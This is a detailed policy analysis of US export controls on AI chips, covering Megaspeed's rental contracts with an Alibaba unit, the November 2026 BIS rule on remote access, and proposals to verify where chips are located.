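Megaspeed's main business was renting out chips that stayed in data centers outside China. Its rentals show how large a lawful gap in the controls could become. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne carries the Reuters story as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the total in Singapore dollars.

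Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, was one of the largest customers. The table uses figures from The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a companion list by Reuters. The last column is a rough conversion based on peak 16-bit speed. It assumes eight chips per server, and full racks of 72 chips for the GB300 modules and the two deposits, which fits the price of well over $3 million each.

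| Entry in the records | Size | Value | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix order from Aivres | 249 GB300 modules | $804 million | 45,000 |
| Speedmatrix order from Aivres | 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 19,000 |
| Speedmatrix order from Aivres | 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| Speedmatrix order from Aivres | 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 9,000 |
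| Speedmatrix order from Aivres | 818 H200 servers | about $199 million | 7,000 |
| Apex supplementary agreement | 44,820 petaflops | $1.1 billion | 45,000 |
| Apex agreement | 2,248 computing modules | $445 million | 18,000, if these are H200 servers |
| Apex refundable deposit | 615 systems | $2.12 billion | 112,000 |
| Apex refundable deposit | 440 Blackwell systems | $1.52 billion | 80,000 |

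Adding up the whole column would not give a reliable total, because the entries include deposits and amendments to the same agreement, and Reuters could not establish which deals the parties completed.

Some of the figures for Speedmatrix's orders match those in Apex's agreements. A GB300 rack has a published peak of 180 petaflops (180 thousand trillion operations per second) in dense 16-bit calculation, so 249 racks provide 44,820 petaflops, exactly the capacity that Apex was to receive by the end of February 2026. Another Apex agreement lists 2,248 modules, the same as the number of H200 servers that Speedmatrix ordered. The Reuters stories do not connect these figures, and the matches could be coincidental, but Speedmatrix seems to have ordered particular machines with Apex in mind.

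This would be normal for a cloud company, which may not want to spend $800 million before it has a customer. But it matters legally, because rules from 2023 restricted shipments of chips that someone acquires on behalf of a Chinese company and left renting out computing power largely outside the controls. When a provider buys machines for a single Chinese customer, whether it is renting to that customer or buying on its behalf may depend on details of the contract, such as who owns the machines and who may move them.

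The point-of-sale check in these deals concerned a Malaysian buyer and a site in a country to which chip exports did not yet need a licence. The chips would also have passed a later location check if the racks were where Speedmatrix said. The evidence of Chinese involvement was in the customer contracts, which name Apex. Anyone with those contracts and a corporate register could have traced Apex to Alibaba without examining the chips.

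The records do not, however, show who ultimately used the computing power or whether Chinese companies used it remotely, and they contain no evidence that hardware reached China. Washington blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed over possible diversion. Alibaba disputes the decision and says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed has said that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Neither company responded to Reuters about the records.

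At 40 percent utilisation, the 44,820 petaflops in the supplementary agreement alone would yield about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, enough for five training runs at the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order. Even counting only 16-bit speed, that capacity is about 60 times the 12 million TPP at which the November 2026 rule begins to apply.

Chinese developers seem to depend on such arrangements. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas. Moonshot has an interest in how governments view the new rule, and the anonymous forecast is hard to check. Still, a lab with plenty of equivalent chips at home would not expect such a delay.

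Politicians tend to discuss rental and smuggling together. In his opening statement in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), committee chairman Tim Scott moved directly from reports of diverted chips to reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Rental and smuggling may have similar effects on Chinese AI development, but smugglers have to conceal the chips, whereas cloud providers often had no reason to conceal rentals before November 2026.

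### Change of purpose

The main accusations in the cases above concern where chips went or who got to use them. None concerns a company that kept its chips, used them itself and ran something other than what it had declared. Such a case would be much harder to find.

A weather firm that starts training a language model on its chips leaves no shipment, invoice or customer contract to find. The only direct evidence is in the machines' logs and measurements, which the company controls. The end-use statement may also be too vague to contradict. "AI research and cloud services", for example, would cover many projects, including some that BIS would have wanted to know about.

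An outsider might learn of a change of purpose from an employee, or from a technical paper in which the developer names its hardware. Neither is likely if the new purpose is secret, and a military laboratory would have particular reason to keep it secret. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that such changes are rare.

The question probably matters most for H200s sold legally to China. If a commercial buyer in Shanghai passes some to a military contractor in the same city, a check that the chips are in the approved country will not detect the transfer. Evans (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* that Teter knew of no Nvidia checks inside China to verify where shipped H200s had ended up.

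According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter was asked about reports that two companies proposed as intermediaries for H200 sales might be smuggling fronts, and responded by questioning whether preventing diversion within China mattered. That response fits a policy of limiting China's total computing power, but not one of keeping chips from its military.

At the sale, an exporter can compare the buyer's declared purpose with its known line of business. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low. It might catch a furniture importer that claims to need a supercomputer, but a real weather company would pass the check and could still change its plans after the sale.

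### How much computing power took each route

Estimates of the total are rough and measure different things. Court cases give dollar amounts for schemes that investigators discovered. Forecasts give the number of chips per year, including undetected ones. Data-center surveys give the power capacity of equipment in place at one time.

Public records of resale allow a rough estimate of the number of chips involved. In Megaspeed's records, an H100 or H200 server costs about $245,000. At that price, the $510 million in servers allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 would contain about 17,000 chips. If the servers held newer B200s, there would be fewer chips, but each would be more than twice as fast, so the total computing power might be similar. The Gatekeeper guilty pleas cover roughly another 5,000 chips, including attempted exports.

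If every server in the alleged $2.5 billion of Super Micro purchases went to China, the total would be around 80,000 H100s, but prosecutors do not say that all of them did. Their press release also gives no clear count. An FBI official quoted in it refers to "hundreds of servers" diverted, while the description of the scheme mentions thousands of replicas. Totals from court cases leave out undetected diversion, but they may also overstate the amount because some are only allegations.

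CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), written before these cases, made a forecast that now looks low. It estimated that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China if they made a concerted effort. Its best guess for 2023 was only hundreds, or plausibly the low thousands. The paper studied likely routes, made assumptions about enforcement and success rates, and simulated two large-scale routes.

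Under different plausible assumptions, the simulations gave estimates from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips a year. The highest estimate was about 4 percent of the paper's forecast for world AI chip production in 2025. The paper warned that many inputs were subjective and that the result mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was plausible. If the Super Micro allegations are true, one group moved a typical year's worth of chips in about three weeks. That amount is still within the simulated range, but the range is so wide that it is difficult to contradict.

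SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, tracks data centers in China and reports more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips there. In a wider survey, the firm uses building-level data on more than 1,000 facilities and finds over 24 gigawatts of capacity in total (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, 2026). Restricted chips would thus account for roughly 6 percent of that total.

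If an H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them, though the number depends heavily on the type of chip. The chips in a building cannot be determined from its size and power supply, so any estimate for restricted chips needs further evidence about who bought what. Restricted chips were not necessarily smuggled, because Chinese companies legally bought some before BIS tightened its thresholds in 2023, and those may still be running. On the underlying survey, Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

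The Megaspeed records allow a partial estimate for rental. The five Speedmatrix orders in the table add up to nearly 100,000 H100 equivalents, if they do not overlap and Aivres delivered all of them. Reuters separately reported that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. At the hardware prices in the records, that sum would buy roughly 140,000 to 240,000 H100 equivalents. But rental payments also cover buildings, electricity and profit, some deposits are refundable, and an advance payment may be only part of the price. The true capacity could therefore be well outside that range.

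These figures are not enough to tell whether Chinese companies got more computing power from smuggled chips or rented ones. One Alibaba subsidiary may have arranged to rent more computing power than the largest alleged smuggling scheme delivered. But if smuggled chips account for a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts, they amount to about 200,000 H100 equivalents, roughly what Apex's advance payments would buy.

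## Rules that continue to bind after the sale

Some of the duties BIS attaches to AI chips last long after delivery. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets data center operators in certain countries ask BIS to vet them in advance. An approved operator can receive chips without a licence for each shipment, but it must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a similar status for companies with data centers in several countries. According to the version that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026, these companies had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips from one country to another under the authorization. They also had to give notice before building in a country they had not already told BIS about. BIS could have added conditions or required a licence before a move took place. A geographic quota also barred some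 companies from transferring or installing more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power in the places it covered.

The January 2026 licences for H200s and similar chips put a continuing duty on the Chinese buyer. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the ultimate consignee, the company that finally receives the chips, to use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. An independent laboratory must confirm the technical specifications of every shipment before the chips leave the United States.

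The customer screening is therefore the main safeguard once the chips are running, and the company doing it is in China. That company may have to turn away a Chinese military laboratory that its own government would like it to serve. Tang and Tran expect the H200 policy to be hard to enforce, and this conflict is a good reason to agree with them.

### The Diffusion Rule and the May 2026 guidance

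The Diffusion Rule would have gone much further by limiting how much computing power many countries could accumulate. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) puts each country's allocation at 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could have raised a country's allocation by up to 100 percent if its government made security commitments.

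BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced models. Weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on other chips. A regulator that controls only chips cannot control a finished model that its developer sends abroad. BIS never enforced the framework, and in November 2026 it formally removed the control on weights along with most of the framework's other provisions.

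Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The Diffusion Rule reworked this part of the regulations, so when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, some exporters no longer knew whether the old one applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to clear this up. The guidance confirmed that the 2023 requirement "continues to apply".

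Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, suggests that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months. Trump administration officials disputed that there was any gap in the licence requirement. The 18-month figure looks too high, because little more than a year passed between the non-enforcement announcement and the guidance. But whether there was a gap matters to anyone who sold chips to a Chinese subsidiary during that year, because those sales needed licences if the requirement never lapsed.

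The guidance dealt with Chinese companies that wanted to own chips abroad. It did not stop the same companies from renting them.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts rental through a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24. The rule uses "SI" where almost everyone else would write "AI". BIS explains in a footnote that SI stands for "Super Intelligence" and that the usage comes from an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Despite the new term, the rule covers chips and computers in the existing 3A090 and 4A090 categories, along with related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

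BIS restricted what the owner of a chip may do with it, rather than declaring that renting out chips is itself an export, which would have contradicted its 2009 and 2014 opinions. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The same applies to reexports and in-country transfers. The data center can be in any foreign country, including a close US ally.

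The rule covers both "direct or indirect" access, so an operator cannot ignore a Chinese developer because the developer rents through a local reseller. It also covers foreign-made products that contain American chips, such as a server built in Taiwan. Under the EAR's usual *de minimis* provisions, such a product can fall outside the regulations if controlled US content makes up a small enough share of its value, but Morrison Foerster notes that companies cannot rely on those provisions here.

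BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption either way. A Malaysian operator that wants to rent H200s to a Chinese company therefore faces no presumption of denial, but the Chinese company would face one if it wanted to buy the same chips for its own site in Malaysia. There is a reasonable case for this odd difference, since an operator can cut off a tenant, but an exporter cannot easily recover chips it has sold.

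### The 12 million TPP threshold

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. With the H100's TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

A data center that supplies 758 H100s to a Chinese company is just below the threshold, and a 759th would cross it. With eight chips to a server, the operator would cross it on connecting the 95th server. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. At the published 16-bit speed of Nvidia's GB300 racks, about 300 chips, or slightly more than four racks, are enough.

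To see what a developer could do with that much hardware, assume again that the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak:

758 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

At this rate, a training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 386 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten and a half years, by which time the chips would be obsolete. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times if the chips achieved the same utilisation.

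The threshold is very strict if the aim is to prevent runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, 43 times the threshold, to finish one in 90 days. It is less strict for smaller models, because a developer could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over a year while staying under the threshold.

BIS says that it is also concerned about running advanced models, and a few hundred chips matter much more for that than for training them. If one copy of a large model fits on a single eight-chip server, 94 servers can run 94 copies at once, and each copy can handle many requests. A developer could also use the servers to adapt an existing model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. BIS says only that computing power at its chosen threshold can be used to train or run advanced models, which would be equally true of many other thresholds.

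### Linked data centers

The rule also counts computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot always stay below the threshold by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese company access to 500 H100s at a site in Malaysia and another 500 at a site in Indonesia, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is about 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

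The definition describes how many large cloud companies normally run their networks. Two sites can share work and keep copies of each other's data without a connection fast enough to train one model together, so the clause may combine chips that could never form a single training cluster. That is less of a problem for inference, which spreads easily over several sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with multiple sites to consider whether to separate computing for D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

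The definition does not seem to combine data centers that belong to unconnected companies. A developer that rents from two such companies may have access to more than 12 million TPP in total, although neither company supplies that much.

### Per customer or in total?

If several Chinese companies rent chips in the same data center, the rule's effect depends heavily on whether the operator must count their chips together. The table shows what would happen under each reading.

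| Customers from D:5 countries or Macau | TPP supplied | Counted per customer | Counted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | Licence | Licence |
| Three unrelated companies with 400 H100s each | 6.3 million each, 19 million in all | No licence | Licence |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent with 500 H100s each | 7.9 million each, 15.8 million in all | Depends on whether the parent is the customer | Licence |
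| Ten unrelated companies with 50 H100s each | 0.8 million each, 7.9 million in all | No licence | No licence |

BIS's explanation of the rule does not settle whether computing power is counted separately for each customer. Its description of the main licence requirement refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests a separate count, but its description of what happens when a data center changes its use refers to "companies". The law firms differ in the same way. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses "an entity", while Morrison Foerster uses "companies". The word "aggregate" doesn't help much, since it may mean only that the operator adds up its chips.

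Counting each customer separately would fit the aim of stopping companies from training advanced models, because three unrelated tenants are unlikely to pool their chips for one training run. But the restriction applies to chips for a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power, so the data center's total is the more natural measure. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate D:5 and Macau customers from everyone else also makes more sense if those customers are counted together.

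The combined count therefore seems somewhat more likely, but the question is open. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and the method of aggregation, among other points, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Until BIS answers, a cautious operator would count its customers together.

### What a company has to know

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction. An exporter needs a licence under this section if it has seen a business plan in which the buyer will rent the whole data center to a Chinese AI company. It doesn't need one if the data center has no Chinese customers and it has no reason to expect any, even though one might arrive later.

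The exporter therefore has to learn about its customer's customers. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence", which includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. This search is wider than the licence requirement. For example, if a Chinese fund owns 20 percent of an AI company that has its headquarters in Singapore and no Chinese ultimate parent, the stake alone does not bring the company within the restriction, but the data center operator is still supposed to look for it.

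### Changes of use and existing services

The change-of-use clause covers what the exporter could not have known at the time of sale. If a covered company later starts to receive significant computing power, the owner or operator needs a licence, as in the example of the Malaysian data center that changed its tenant. BIS can call this a transfer because a change of end use is enough to count as one.

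A new tenant is the simplest case, but existing tenants can also trigger the rules. A Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s in the first year and another 100 in the second, which would bring it above the threshold. Or a Chinese company might take over a Japanese tenant that rents 1,000 H100s. The chips and the contract would stay the same, but the operator would now be supplying a covered company. The operator would therefore have to track changes in its tenants' ownership as well as their orders.

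Data centers that already provided such services before the rule's publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual penalty for missing a deadline and may reflect a weakness in BIS's position. The chips have already arrived, and an operator that keeps the same tenant has not obviously exported, reexported or transferred anything. BIS can still threaten to withhold the next shipment, which should work well on a company that plans to expand with American chips but less well on one that already has all the chips it wants.

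### The five added countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers these countries to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement has no 12 million TPP threshold and applies whether or not the data center has Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

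Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the country licence requirement only, subject to reporting. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without the country licence that a Malaysian competitor needs, but it still needs a licence under the data-center control if it rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer.

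BIS also warns that countries whose governments tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. If a country fails to supervise its data centers, honest companies there could therefore lose access to chips, and even exporters in unrelated industries could be affected.

### A limit on capacity with an exemption for content

The rule's two main tests for remote use are how much computing capacity is available to a customer and where that customer or its parent has its headquarters. The rule does not require operators to measure computation, and they could apply both tests with a list of chips, a set of contracts and an ownership chart.

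Basing the threshold on capacity makes the rule easier to administer, but capacity is a poor guide to how much computing a customer does. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for five years at 40 percent utilisation would perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP without crossing the threshold. A company that rents 2,000 for one day at the same utilisation would perform about 6.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a six-hundredth as much, yet its provider would be over the threshold.

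The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a threat, is different because no one can decide whether it applies without knowing what the chips are being used for.

The rule is difficult to apply because whether a provider needs a licence can depend on how its customer uses the chips. If a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s and uses them all to recommend products, the provider needs no licence. If the retailer uses 1,500 for recommendations and 500 to train a language model, the answer may depend on whether the 1,500 exempt chips count towards the threshold. If it uses all 2,000 for recommendations during the day but trains a language model at night, when fewer people are shopping, the provider cannot detect the change from the number of chips or the name on the contract.

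Alibaba could be such a customer. It runs large online shops and also develops AI models, so it could have a genuine need for both kinds of computing. The exemption is most useful to companies like this, whose AI development BIS wants to restrict. An operator that relies on a customer's declaration is in the same position as an exporter that relies on an end-use statement, except that the operator can ask again every month.

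### Criticism of the rule

Some of the criticism concerns who wrote the rule. In its press release, BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council both ordered and wrote it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Stan: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Unusual authorship doesn't make a rule bad, and the other agencies may have had good reasons to take over. But BIS staff handle chip classifications and licence applications every day, and one would expect them to catch problems like the uncertainty over how to count customers. The rule also shows smaller signs of haste, such as the instruction to obtain a licence "with [sic] 90 days" of the effective date.

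A more serious objection, from Morrison Foerster, is that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. If Wiley is right that data centers were free to offer such access before November 2026, an operator that rented chips to a Chinese developer in 2025 generally did nothing wrong. But the operator may have to defend a deal that its lawyers had approved if the government can show that earlier rules covered it.

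BIS has some grounds for calling the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". An exporter already needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" a company with a Chinese parent, even if the chips went to a third country. If a data center bought its machines solely to serve one Chinese tenant, BIS could say that the exporter had shipped them for that tenant. The argument is much weaker for a general cloud provider that bought chips first and found Chinese customers later.

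Operators can also point to the rule's structure in reply. BIS created a new section of the regulations, a new threshold and a 90-day period in which existing services can apply for licences, and it would hardly have needed all of these if the services had already been illegal. The rule's supporters in Congress unintentionally make much the same point. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praises the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", but a company that used a loophole may have defeated the law's purpose without necessarily breaking the law.

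The government has a stronger case for acting now than it has about the past. BIS had restricted sales to Chinese companies in China and their subsidiaries abroad, but left them able to rent the same chips by the thousand. It argues that this much computing power could help them build models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation, wherever the chips are. Anyone who accepts that reason for restricting shipments has little reason to ignore rentals of the same size. Whether BIS can enforce the rule against foreign operators is a separate question.

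### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority to regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then control remote access directly, without having to identify an export or transfer of the hardware.

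The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as backers of the Senate version. The bill then needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, and Congress was still considering it when Tang and Tran wrote their memo.

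The bill could close an apparent gap in the November rule. A chip that Nvidia sells to a data center in Virginia has undergone no export, reexport or in-country transfer, so the rule seems not to apply if the data center rents the chip to a company in Beijing. The rule would apply to a large enough rental from Malaysia. Tang and Tran describe the bill as covering foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States.

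## Verifying where the chips are

Most export rules still depend on which country a chip is in, so location is a natural first check for a regulator after a sale. Location is also easier to check than who uses the chip or why, because an inspector can find out whether a server is in the building named on the licence without reading anybody's data.

### Inspections in person and by video

Under the procedure Avellar and Grunewald set out, the data center company sends inspectors its licence, shipping records, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks before a visit. The inspectors then check the serial numbers on a random sample of machines against the list. Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors to test that the machines work, to guard against replicas like those in the Super Micro case. The strongest confirmation would be attestation, in which a running chip proves its identity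 with a cryptographic key.

A small sample is enough to detect a large diversion. Suppose the Malaysian company has secretly sold 25 of its 125 servers. If inspectors ask to see ten servers picked at random from the list, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one will be missing. If the company has sold only five, the chance falls to about 35 percent.

Inspectors without a reliable list can still notice some problems, such as a building too small to hold the chips its owner bought. Even a perfect inspection establishes only where the machines are that day. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and labour-intensive, and would reserve them mainly for high-risk exports. They also think the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources.

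Video checks are cheaper. Fixed cameras can film the racks continuously, or staff can carry a camera through the building while an auditor directs them. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-indicating containers. The main worry is fake footage, which AI can now generate in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that prove their identity cryptographically and keep each other in view. During a walkthrough, the auditor can also ask staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check as medium in effectiveness.

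In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine visits to particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Chip inspectors who visit only declared data centers could likewise miss a secret one.

### Asking for a chip back

A regulator could ask the owner to send in a chip instead of sending an inspector to the chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for random return requests, the regulator picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check that it is genuine and return it. Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, though it cannot show which building the chip came from.

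The proposal relies on data centers' existing practice of replacing broken chips. In a study at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, operators replaced about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia chips per year. Avellar and Grunewald infer that return requests would increase this work by only a small fraction.

That may be true across a whole country, but not at a site that a regulator wants to check closely. At the same rate, the Malaysian company would replace four or five of its 1,000 chips a year. One return request a year would add little work, but it would have only a 20 percent chance of revealing that a fifth of the chips were gone. Ten requests would raise the chance to about 89 percent and roughly triple the number of chips that staff have to remove, which is still a modest burden for the operator. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a counterfeit,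 so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

Return requests also require a registry, a central record of each chip's serial number and owner. It would help with other checks too. If two companies reported the same serial number, for example, BIS would know that something was wrong. But the registry would go out of date whenever somebody resold a chip without telling BIS, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that resellers and governments everywhere would cooperate.

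CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands. This organisation could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET is less enthusiastic than Avellar and Grunewald about having owners mail in chips. It considers measuring a chip's location remotely more robust, with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious.

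### Timing a chip's reply

The remote method that CSET favours is delay-based location verification, also known as ping-based verification. It works because no signal can travel faster than light:

1. A landmark server, whose location the regulator knows, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends back the result.
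3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because the number is different each time.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into an upper limit on the chip's distance.

The formula is:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a signal from a Singapore landmark to a chip in Hong Kong and back travels about 5,200 km. That takes at least 26 milliseconds, even if the cable is straight and the chip signs its reply instantly.

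Now suppose the landmark receives a valid reply from a Malaysian chip in 6 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 600 km away, so it is not in Hong Kong or mainland China. Even the island of Hainan, in China's far south, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore.

A cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no connection can beat. The limits are then looser:

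| Round-trip time to Singapore | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Rules out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ms | 600 km | 900 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only at fibre speed |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. Cables take detours, networks get congested and the chip needs time to sign, so a chip 100 km away might take 6 milliseconds or even 40 to reply. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. If every reply is slow, the chip might be in China or just have a bad connection.

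An owner who deliberately slowed the replies would only make the chip seem farther away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that this could make the range of possible locations suspiciously wide, perhaps the entire globe, and so alert the regulator to tampering. Making a distant chip look close is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a capable adversary might falsify the timing or take over a landmark server. The method also depends on the hardware resisting tampering well enough that nobody extracts the chip's key.

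A limit of 600 km is too wide for some purposes. Part of Indonesia is within 600 km of Singapore, so a single landmark in Singapore might not detect it if the Malaysian company moved 25 servers to an Indonesian site. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Chips close to a restricted country are the hardest to verify as being outside it. Taipei is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries.

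GPS is more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. This would show if a few servers had been removed, but not if the whole group had been moved together.

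### Nvidia's software and the cost of a network

Engineers have built a rudimentary version of the timing method for the H100. The prototype matters because it ran on a chip already on the market, but it doesn't show how well the method would work against a determined smuggler.

Nvidia has since developed its own software, Fleet Intelligence, mainly to help customers monitor the health of their chips. It announced the software in December 2025, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that it was generally available at no cost. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays and telemetry, the readings that machines report about themselves, to assess where chips are.

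On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, so the requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed. According to EconoTimes, the system covers more than 100,000 chips. That is not many, since the five Speedmatrix orders in Megaspeed's records total about 70,000.

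Nvidia also has a commercial interest in what its software finds. It could lose a large customer by reporting missing chips, and it did not tell the government after it stopped selling to Megaspeed. To avoid this conflict of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers.

Cost is not a strong objection to the timing itself. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Drawing on the same research, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of a system at scale higher, at under $1 million to develop the firmware (the low-level software on the chip) plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Spread over a million chips, the top of that range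 is $12.50 per chip per year, while an H100 costs about $30,000 at the server prices in Megaspeed's records.

These figures exclude the work of following up failed checks. If one in a thousand of those million chips failed to give a convincing reply each week, somebody would have to investigate 1,000 cases a week, most of them probably innocent. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

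### Chips that have not been switched on

The timing method works only once someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, when smugglers have some of their best opportunities. A registry would help a little, because BIS could look for chips that should have started replying but haven't. But servers can sit unopened for months, as Huang testified, and by the time BIS asked questions, smuggled chips could already be running in China.

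Some data centers keep their machines off outside networks for security. They would need physical audits or some other check instead.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. In June, the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

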